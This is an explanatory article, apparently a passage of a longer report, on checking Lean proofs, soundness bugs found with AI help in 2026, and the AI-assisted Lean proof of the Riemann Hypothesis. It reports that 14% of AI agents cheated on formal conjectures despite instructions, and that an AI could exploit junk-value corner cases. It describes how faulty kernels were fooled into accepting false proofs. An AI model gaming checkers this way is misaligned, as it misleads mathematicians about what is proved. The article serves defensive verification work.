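| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2 |

The statement excludes the negative even integers because they are known zeros, called trivial, and the hypothesis doesn't concern them. The code uses n + 1 because n can be 0. Since `s.re` is a real number, Lean treats `1 / 2` as a real number too. In natural numbers 1/2 would be 0, and the statement would put the zeros on the wrong line.

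The condition `s ≠ 1` deals with a junk value. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib's version must have one. The statement Loeffler first announced lacked this condition. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out that if the value at 1 happened to be 0, then 1 would be a zero with the wrong real part and the statement would be trivially false. Nobody had chosen the value, which came from a step that subtracts 1/(1 − s). At s = 1 this is 1/0, which Lean defines as 0. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that the value is about −0.98, so the original statement was sound, but only by luck. They warn that an AI system could exploit such a corner case and lead mathematicians to believe that it had settled a conjecture.

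Most of the risk of error in this statement comes from `riemannZeta`, whose definition depends on thousands of lines of Lean. Mathematicians can identify the zeta function without reading that code, because it is the only function that equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1 and has a complex derivative everywhere except at 1. Mathlib also has proofs of well-known facts about it, such as Euler's result that its value at 2 is π²/6. A wrong definition would almost certainly have made one of these proofs impossible.

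People can also state the same hypothesis in different ways. In 2020, Gomes and Kontorovich wrote a Lean version that uses a related function. Loeffler and Stoll hadn't tried to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Checking is much easier with one agreed statement, and Comparator can check any Lean proof of the hypothesis, including the one that appeared in November 2026, against Mathlib's statement.

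### The discussion of standards

In December 2025 Jason Rute, a former mathematician who works with Lean, argued in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that Lean users weren't ready for the claims they were about to receive. He pointed out that amateurs, professional mathematicians and AI systems were all starting to offer Lean proofs as evidence. He wanted clear guidance on what counts as a proof, thorough testing of Comparator and, for open problems, agreed challenge files that import only Mathlib.

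Elliot Glazer wanted every open problem in a file that anyone could paste into Lean's online editor. He imagined a website where people could submit a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and get back either congratulations or the first error, and he thought experts had already examined Mathlib's version of the hypothesis thoroughly. Buzzard doubted that guidance would help with cranks, who would ignore it and believe their chatbot. Boris Alexeev, who had used Aristotle to solve problem 124, thought misformalization was the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat, and wanted the existing guidance to mention it by name.

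Joseph Myers pointed out that challenge files can be short only once Mathlib has the definitions they need. At the time, Formal Conjectures relied on more than 4,000 lines of its own code. Mathlib also lacked the definitions needed to state some famous problems. A month earlier, Buzzard had noted that it defined neither of the two quantities equated in the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another million-dollar problem. The American Institute of Mathematics also lists that conjecture as not formalized.

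Using an existing formal statement has worked well. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations uses the statement from Formal Conjectures, with changes only to technical details such as imports and notation, so people other than the claimant had written and reviewed it. The collection also supplied the target statements for Lean proofs of two other results announced in 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, which concerns the six-dimensional sphere.

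In the discussion, Timothy Chow said he thought it was very hard for an average referee to make sure that the Lean version of an ordinary theorem in a preprint matches the text, even if the author is honest and helpful. He suggested setting that problem aside and starting with famous conjectures like these. Less than a year later, OpenAI released 300 manuscripts with Lean proofs at once, and someone needs to compare each formal statement with the problem it is meant to settle.

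## Can the checker be fooled?

Experts may agree that a formal statement is the right one, and Lean may have accepted a proof of it. Readers still have to trust that Lean's rules don't lead to a contradiction, that the kernel's code applies those rules correctly, and that no other program interferes with the kernel. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI systems found a series of faults in the kernel and the software around it. Several of these could make Lean accept proofs of false statements.

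A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. In Lean, people usually demonstrate one by proving `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Since every statement follows from `False`, someone could use a single soundness bug to "prove" both the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation.

### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

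The conjecture is open, so nobody could reject the file just because of its conclusion. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, which showed that the fault was in the checker. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported the bug, according to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). They released a corrected version the same day.

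The kernel had failed to check part of a definition. Lean users can define new types, including nested ones, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites a nested definition in a simpler form before checking it. If the definition had a parameter that it never used, the rewriting dropped the expression supplied for that parameter, so the kernel never checked it. An expression of the wrong type could therefore be accepted and used to help prove `False`. In ordinary code, Lean's elaborator catches the error before the definition reaches the kernel, but Kumar's file sent its definition straight to the kernel.

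The old nanoda checked the place that the kernel skipped, but it wrongly accepted the hidden expression in Kumar's file because of an unrelated fault in how it handled expressions that extract one part of a larger object. The file therefore got past both programs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the fault, and a corrected nanoda had been available for about a week.

Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the kernel fix, suggested that both faults came to light in the same month because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

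Lean (2026) warned in its notes for the corrected version that the fault could also fool Comparator, which relies on a kernel to check the proof itself. The notes advised anyone who has to guard against dishonest proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

### Other faults found that summer

A Lean file can contain programs, such as custom tactics, that run while Lean processes the file. A hostile program could interfere with the kernel if both run in the same process. Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean's developers fixed a fault of this kind, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's notes, the fault added no new danger because such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect Comparator.

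After the Collatz case, the developers searched the kernel for similar weaknesses. The August 10 Lean release lists 12 kernel changes, two of which fix soundness bugs that could affect Comparator users, including the Collatz bug. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`, which the developers blocked in the August 21 release.

| Release with the fix | Found by | What went wrong | Other checkers |
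|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | A hostile program could trick a kernel running in the same process | Comparator was not affected |
| July 28 | Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel skipped part of a nested definition | An old nanoda accepted the file because of a different fault; lean4lean had the same fault as the kernel |
| August 21 | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Whether the kernel judged two expressions equal could depend on what it had compared earlier | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
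| August 21 | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | When the kernel couldn't tell whether something was a statement, it answered no instead of rejecting the file | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably did not have the fault |
| August 21 | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | A counter in the computer's memory could overflow | Checkers that don't run on Lean's own software were not affected |

According to Lean's notes from September, Selsam's three faults matter only to people checking proofs from untrusted sources, because each needs deliberately constructed input to trigger it. The developers also made the kernel re-check the rules it generates and limited the size of the numbers it will compute.

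AI-written proofs are one reason to take deliberate attempts to fool a checker seriously. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that Google DeepMind ran 100 AI agents on 71 formal conjectures and found that 14% cheated despite instructions not to.

### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

While trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, staff at the security company Trail of Bits found a fault that did not involve the kernel. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text had two conflicting meanings. For an extreme input, its definition in Lean's logic gives an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. According to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, this conflict was enough to derive a contradiction and so "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines of code, whereas Anthropic's genuine formalization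 has 13 million lines.

Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside the fake proof, but the proof relied on a false axiom that `native_decide` had added after a compiled calculation. The kernel had correctly checked that the theorem followed from that axiom. `#print axioms` listed the axiom after the three standard ones, and Comparator would have rejected the proof unless the user had permitted the axiom.

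About 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported the fault, a developer proposed a fix for the part that could corrupt memory. The mismatch between the two meanings took five days to repair.

### Checking a proof outside Lean

A user can keep a hostile file away from the kernel by exporting the finished proof and having a checker read the export in a fresh process. The export lists definitions, statements and proof terms, and contains no program that runs during checking. Comparator works this way, so Hulin's fault did not affect it.

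Export also lets other people write checkers. Each checker needs code to read the exported file and its own version of the kernel's rules. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that writing one takes more than an afternoon but is well within the reach of a dedicated amateur. Nanoda reads these files, as does lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs such checkers on a shared set of test files. In February 2026, Breitner reported in the Zulip Chat Archive that it had five checkers, three of them complete. By late November it had 36 entries in 14 programming languages, including COBOL, Solidity (a language for blockchain programs) and the typesetting system TeX. Some are variants of the same program, and two are versions of the official kernel.

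Each entry is tested on 97 invalid proofs, which it should reject, and 150 valid ones, which it should accept. It may also decline a file it can't handle. In the ranking, accepting an invalid proof counts more than any other mistake, because a wrong rejection only wastes time.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Files declined | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
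| Official kernel | C++ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17.0 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9.6 minutes |

One of the seven valid proofs that lean4lean rejects is OpenAI's Lean work on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. The official kernel, nanoda and con-leche all accept it. A rejection by lean4lean alone doesn't show that the proof is wrong, since lean4lean depends on the version of Lean it was built for. But somebody has to find out why the checkers disagree, which may expose a fault in one of them.

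Nine of the 36 entries in the Lean Kernel Arena accept at least one invalid proof. One of the nine is a checker that an AI agent wrote on its own in a new language called Vow. The checker's page describes it as "sound-by-construction", but it accepts two invalid proofs. The tests can reveal only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to include, so a checker with a perfect score may still have faults.

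### One in a million

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. If a second checker has the same failure rate and its faults are independent of the first's, one invalid proof in a million will pass both.

If two checkers each accept one in 1,000 invalid proofs and their errors are independent, both will accept the same invalid proof one time in a million. If the second checker accepts a tenth of the invalid proofs that the first accepts, the combined rate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. If the second checker is a copy of the first, the rate stays at one in 1,000.

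Several checkers share code. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had translated the affected code from the official kernel. Nanobruijn is a version of nanoda that Claude modified, and sonanoda is also based on nanoda. Kiota was written from scratch, and its developer describes it on the Lean Kernel Arena as "Not a nanoda fork".

Separately written programs can also fail in the same way. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted one of the false proofs from August, although they are written in different languages. Programmers who implement the same complicated rules tend to make mistakes in the same parts.

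The Arena's results also show that different checkers can make the same mistake. Nine entries accept invalid proofs, making 29 such mistakes in total, or about three each on 97 files. Six of the nine wrongly accept the same file, a test of nested definitions. If the mistakes were spread at random, the chance that at least one file would fool six of the nine would be about one in 100,000. Two of the six are variants of one checker, and two more have names that suggest a common origin, so shared code probably explains some of the overlap, but at least three differently named projects failed on that file.

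The one-in-a-million figure also applies only if nobody is looking for a proof that fools both checkers. Someone who tries a million invalid proofs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of passing, has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. If they already know a fault in each checker, they can build a single file that exploits both. Kumar's file combined two such faults with unrelated causes, so independence alone would not have protected a user with old versions of both programs.

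Users would do better to ask how many unrepaired faults an attacker would have to know at once. The current version of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's file. Catching the August fault, which the official kernel and nanoda shared, would have required a third checker without that fault.

### What a verified checker rests on

Testing is poor at finding faults like these because they tend to be in cases the developer never considered. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) also recommends independent checkers and formal verification (a machine-checked proof that a checker follows the rules). His verification work had already exposed one soundness bug in Lean's kernel.

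Con-leche is a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. The proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Any soundness proof for all of Lean's logic has to assume something beyond that logic, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

Carneiro showed in 2019 that the logic of Lean, as it then stood, was consistent if a certain extension of set theory is. That extension adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals to ZFC, the standard list of axioms. Inaccessible cardinals are sizes of infinity so large that the usual methods, such as forming all the subsets of a set, can't produce them from smaller ones. The ZFC axioms aren't enough to prove that they exist, but mathematicians have studied them for almost a century without finding a contradiction.

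A consistent system can still prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it stays consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but the enlarged system proves something false. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, therefore compares what the systems can prove. It shows that Lean and ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So anyone who accepts that set theory should accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

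They have formalized in Lean only half of their argument, the half showing that Lean can prove whatever the set theory can. Trusting Lean requires the other half, that the set theory can prove whatever Lean can, and this still depends on Carneiro's written argument. Carneiro warns that his 2019 proof no longer applies directly, because the current version of Lean has added nested definitions and a new rule about structures. When he described lean4lean, he had not yet worked out exactly which rules valid definitions should add to his formal theory. The July fault was in the kernel's handling of nested definitions, which the theory had not fully covered. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), a talk in January, reported that nobody had yet formalized the set-theoretic soundness proof.

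A checker's soundness proof also depends on several things besides set theory:

- The description of Lean's rules in the proof has to match the rules that Lean is supposed to follow.
- Some checker has to accept the soundness proof. The Arena includes a large file named after con-leche among its valid tests, and the official kernel, nanoda and con-leche itself all accept it. The separate programs are better evidence than con-leche's own verdict.
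- The compiled program has to behave as the proof assumes. The memory fault in August was in the software that runs Lean programs, so a proof about the checker's logic alone would not have ruled it out. Lean's notes from August also disclose that some official releases used an old arithmetic library with bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases.

Translating a checker from Lean into another language avoids faults in Lean's runtime software, but the original's soundness proof does not cover the translation. The translated checker needs either its own soundness proof or a proof that it always gives the same verdicts as the original.

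### A dent in trust or a working repair process

There is strong reason to worry that the checker can be fooled. Lean's designers presented its small kernel and independent checkers as protection against the soundness bugs that had affected Rocq, an older proof assistant. Carneiro writes that nobody reported a kernel soundness bug in any release of Lean 3, the previous version. Lean 4's kernel added features to make it faster, including nested definitions, and these brought soundness bugs. In one month of 2026, the developers fixed at least five faults that people had found with AI, one of which also fooled the main independent checker. Nobody knows how many remain, and stronger models will probably find more.

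The argument for trusting the system is that it exposed its own faults and the developers repaired them quickly. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, says that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that for all its author knows, a "monstrous" one will turn up tomorrow.

A repaired checker can also re-check old work, whereas a journal that learned one of its referees had been careless would struggle to find people to reread every paper that referee had approved. A repaired Lean kernel can re-check all of Mathlib in about half an hour, and the fastest checker in the Arena takes about a minute. In late November, 25 of the Arena's 36 entries, including the repaired official kernel, accepted the whole library. Mathlib's current proofs therefore don't depend on any of the faults that the developers have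 fixed.

The known faults pose less risk to proofs that people wrote in good faith, because triggering them took deliberate construction. The risk is higher for a proof from an AI system whose developer rewarded it for getting past the checker. In that case, an acceptance from before August 2026 is weak evidence until someone repeats the check with current versions. That person should run the official kernel and at least one checker with separate code, and publish the version number of each so that others know which faults each one still had.

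## The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and what remained to be judged

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, on November 20, 2026. Lean's developers had repaired the last of those faults three months earlier. Weeks before the release, Terence Tao had guessed that a proof with AI help might come in 2050. People claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and nearly all of them are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But Lean's developers and users declared this proof correct within a day, although nobody had read it.

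### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any size. Up to a trillion, it predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, rules out a huge error at larger sizes, which counting can't do because people can't count the primes up to every size.

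Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error for the primes up to x is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π) for every x of at least 2,657, where ln x is the natural logarithm. When x is a trillion, √x is a million and ln x is about 27.6, so the limit is about 1.1 million. The actual error is less than 4% of that.

Riemann's own version is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. A zero is an input for which the function returns 0. The hypothesis says that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the trivial ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to x, and the wave's height grows roughly like x raised to the zero's real part. At x = 10¹⁰⁰, a zero with real part 1/2 adds a wave of height about 10⁵⁰, while one with real part 3/4 would add a wave of height about 10⁷⁵.

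### A four-page note and 17 million lines

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, along with the Lean code in 14 archive files. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Volunteers who unpacked it counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found no comments. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written by hand.

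There was no conventional paper. Alpöge wrote that it would be inappropriate to post a mass of unreadable "slop", and in a footnote he put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated this figure, and The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* gave it as the length of the code. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge later apologized for the figure, saying it was a joke, so there is no reliable page count.

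The line count is reliable because anyone can download the files and check it. Reading the code at ten seconds a line would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of 2,000 working hours each. A team of 30, the number of referees in First Proof's second round, would need almost ten months of full-time work. Judging whether each line of Lean follows from the lines before it would take longer.

The note only sketches the argument, which derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, concerning equations over finite number systems. Stepanov counted the solutions of such an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even when a repeated zero is counted as many times as it repeats. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated ten times at every solution, there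 can be at most 100 solutions, and more repetitions for the same degree would lower that limit.

Mathematicians detect a repeated zero by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody can differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. Claude proposed the length of the chain, which is about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

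Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). He expected the Lean code to settle any doubts.

The announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical reason for it. Sceptics could run the code themselves rather than rely on his word.

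### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published a blog post called *And the proof is checked in Lean*, with four questions to ask about any proof described that way. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, the questions are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean.

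On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that the proof met all four criteria and that they had "full confidence" in it. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, which IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reprinted in full. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks and logged them publicly. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks independently and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

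| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts read Mathlib's definitions, and volunteers derived a simpler equivalent statement from the proof | It is the classical hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people built it, and Sutherland rebuilt it in isolation | No errors, and identical exported proofs |
| Does the proof match the statement? | Volunteers ran two comparison tools | Both found an exact match |
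| Is the proof valid? | Sutherland and others ran Lean's own checker and four other checkers | All accepted it, but some longer runs were unfinished on November 22 |

### The statement

Alpöge used the formal statement that was already in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have slipped in a condition that made the theorem easier. A contributor had added the statement years earlier in a change titled *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. Loeffler and Stoll described the definition in a 2025 paper, so number theorists had had plenty of time to object to it.

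The release could still have included an altered copy of Mathlib with a different zeta function. Volunteers ruled this out by comparing the release's Mathlib files with the official ones byte by byte and finding them identical.

Volunteers also found a way to test the result without relying on Mathlib's zeta function. In 1984, Guy Robin proved that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than 1.781 × n × ln(ln n), where 1.781 is a known constant, rounded. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, which is over the limit of about 19,237, so the condition has to start after that number.

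Somebody had already proved in Lean that Mathlib's version of the hypothesis implies Robin's inequality. Volunteers combined that proof with Alpöge's to get a Lean proof of the inequality itself, which passed a full run of Comparator. A reader who distrusts the thousands of lines behind Mathlib's zeta function can rely on this theorem instead, because its statement involves only divisors and logarithms. Robin's published paper proves that the inequality implies the hypothesis.

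### The build

All 175,187 files compiled without errors. Dozens of people reported the same result on their own machines, and their builds produced the same exported proof. Sutherland also rebuilt the code in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the computer, to guard against malicious programs in the files. This build's export was identical to the original.

A Lean file can compile even if it contains `sorry`, so volunteers searched the text for `sorry`, for added axioms and for commands that bypass the kernel, and found none. They did have some minor technical problems: one file compiled slightly differently each time, though the proof did not change, and some checkers that came with a newer version of Lean couldn't read the older export.

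### The match between proof and statement

The community wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, the checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness, then compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code. Both confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's, with no redefined terms. The tools matched all five main theorems in the code, the hypothesis and four generalized versions, with their intended statements, according to *Гипотеза Римана*, an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

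### The kernels

The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's own checker replayed every file and accepted it. Nanoda, con-leche and con-ron also accepted the proof. Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds with 80 threads, and con-leche took about three and a quarter minutes. Lean4lean stopped on five files because it reached a limit on the number of calculation steps, but all five passed after Sutherland raised the limit.

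Some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip the checks Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July had also sent its definition straight to the kernel. Skipping those checks is legitimate and can save a lot of time on a proof this large, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, which is a good reason to check the proof with several kernels.

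The five programs fall into about three separately written groups. Lean4lean shares code with the official kernel, con-ron seems to be closely related to con-leche, and nanoda is separate. To pass all five, a false proof would have to trigger an unrepaired fault in each group. According to the joint statement, con-leche and con-ron also come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

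A few checks were still running when Sutherland updated his log on November 22 (at 16:10 UTC, according to menow.fr). Lean's official kernel hadn't finished replaying the full export, and the kernel stage of the Comparator run on the main proof, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, was also unfinished. The replay that had already succeeded went file by file, so the kernel took the theorems each file imports as given and relied on the checks of earlier files. The unfinished runs put the entire proof through the kernel at once.

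This doesn't quite fit the joint statement, which a day earlier had listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. Both accounts could be right if somebody other than Sutherland had completed a full run, or if the statement was referring to the file-by-file replay. Xataka reports that all the kernels accepted the proof but doesn't mention the long runs separately. No check had rejected the proof by November 22, and on December 4 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize for the problem, described it as formally verified.

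The unfinished runs were unlikely to change the verdict. If the Comparator run on Robin's inequality included the tool's usual kernel step, it had already re-checked everything the inequality depends on, including the proof of the hypothesis. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero". Given that summer's faults, the chance isn't zero, but no refereed proof of comparable length has been checked as strictly.

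### Which generalized version

Alpöge's note also claimed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name for several statements of different strength. The four extra theorems cover Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33 and so on. Up to 100, five primes end in 1, seven in 3, six in 7 and five in 9. The generalized hypothesis limits how unequal such counts can become.

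The theorems hold for every Dirichlet L-function, but the code proves nothing about the zeros of L-functions attached to other objects, such as elliptic curves. Alpöge expects a further generalization, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, to follow with more time. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, so the evidence for the four extra theorems comes from Sutherland's log and the volunteers' runs.

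### The 940-page manuscript

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been working on a proof, without AI. Masullo had spent almost 12 years on a 940-page manuscript, according to Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?*. He had avoided language models because he feared his ideas would end up in their training data.

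Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), citing Scientific American, reports that Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist who had been reviewing the manuscript for months, said it was "undergoing major revision". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo considers it far from finished. Conrad explained that Vakil and Masullo had two bad options, to disclose an unfinished paper or to watch an AI company claim the credit first.

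Experts are checking Masullo's proof by reading it. First Proof's referees needed at least an hour a page, and at that rate one person would need at least 940 hours, or nearly half a working year. It will probably take longer, since Hales's referees needed years. Reviewers also can't give a verdict while the author is still rewriting the text.

Alpöge's result gives them little help because it shows that Masullo's conclusion is true, but not that his argument is sound. An AI system could try to formalize the manuscript once it is stable and report every lemma that fails.

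The manuscript does have one great advantage, which is that Conrad can ask Masullo to explain any step he can't follow, whereas Alpöge can't yet explain large parts of his own proof.

### What the Clay Institute requires

The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Riemann Hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Before the institute considers a prize, an author must publish the solution in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean files on a personal website are unlikely to count as publication, so the two years probably haven't started.

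The rules leave room for argument about whether general acceptance means accepting the theorem or accepting its proof. Most mathematicians may already accept that the theorem is true because the checkers accepted the proof, but accepting the argument itself would require somebody to understand it. The Clay Mathematics Institute firmly chose the second meaning in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4. It called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and wrote that its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects the path to a "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous and does not want to hurry.

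The institute hasn't decided whether an AI-assisted proof can win. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that conversations were continuing. If the institute turned Alpöge down, Masullo's proof could become a candidate, but he would have to finish it and publish it in a refereed journal first.

The Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem for which the institute has awarded the prize, offers a useful precedent. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in three short papers in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years filling in the details and published accounts hundreds of pages long. The institute awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, and he declined it. Alpöge's proof might follow the same route. One large difference is that Perelman understood his argument and answered questions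 about it, which made it much easier for others to write up.

### The case for building on the certificate

Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis or its generalized version. Anyone who needs only the truth of the hypothesis can now drop the assumption, whether or not anybody understands the proof.

One example is a test for whether a large number n is prime. The test checks n against smaller numbers, one at a time, and n fails if any of them shows that it is composite. Eric Bach proved in 1990 that, if the generalized hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, every composite n fails for some number no larger than 2(ln n)². A 100-digit number therefore needs at most about 106,000 checks. This guarantee was conditional until November 2026, and the theorems in Alpöge's code remove the condition.

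Mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they haven't read, trusting the journal and its referees. The Lean check is better evidence than a referee's word. A third of the published papers in Lamport's sample contained errors, and Hales's referees were only 99% certain of his proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes this case well. AI models are statistical and make things up, whereas Lean's checker is an older kind of program that follows its rules literally, as a good referee should. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues similarly about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, pointing out that people checked it with programs they had written themselves. He thinks the remaining distrust is mostly about the ethics of AI companies, and he says that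 Tao now tells people who write to him with a proof to check it in Lean first.

A mistake would also be easy to find and undo. If somebody discovers another soundness bug next year, anyone with a suitable computer can recheck the proof with a repaired nanoda in about half an hour. If the proof then failed, results that rely on the hypothesis would become conditional again, as they were for decades, but most of the mathematics in them would be unaffected.

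### The case that the proof has not done its work

Almost every number theorist already believed that the Riemann Hypothesis was true. The Lean proof confirmed it, which matters for primality tests and for theorems that assume it, but the result didn't surprise them or change what they were trying to prove. They still didn't know why the hypothesis was true.

Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they are fairly sure a solution will require "a new type of mathematics" or a new link between areas that had seemed unrelated. Hector Pasten, who had looked at some of OpenAI's October manuscripts, expects such a link here. He told Scientific American that a proof that is both correct and understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". A Lean proof that mathematicians can't understand doesn't provide that dictionary,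 even if the kernel accepts it.

James Maynard, who had complained that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was hard to learn from, told the BBC that he was "super excited" to see the problem solved. But he found an AI proof that no human fully understands "slightly unsatisfying", because he wants to know why the hypothesis is true. Eugenia Cheng, a mathematician writing in The Observer, doubted that the result was mathematics at all. She compared it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is a fine achievement in helicopter technology but has nothing to do with mountaineering.

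Cheng's helicopter comparison is too harsh. A helicopter leaves the mountain as it was, but the Lean code contains an argument that people can study, and Alpöge chose the direction that led to it. Buzzard's verdict on Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, doesn't apply here either. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that project took 11 days to re-prove a theorem whose proof mathematicians had understood since the 1990s. If the sketch in Alpöge's note is accurate, the Riemann Hypothesis code contains new ideas.

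In February, Live Science described proof as partly a social construct, because a proof is accepted once other mathematicians have analysed it and agreed. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal suspects that even some famous human proofs have problems that nobody has noticed. His point weakens the claim that human reading is the most reliable check of correctness, but it also explains why many mathematicians won't consider the matter settled until some of them can explain the proof to the rest.

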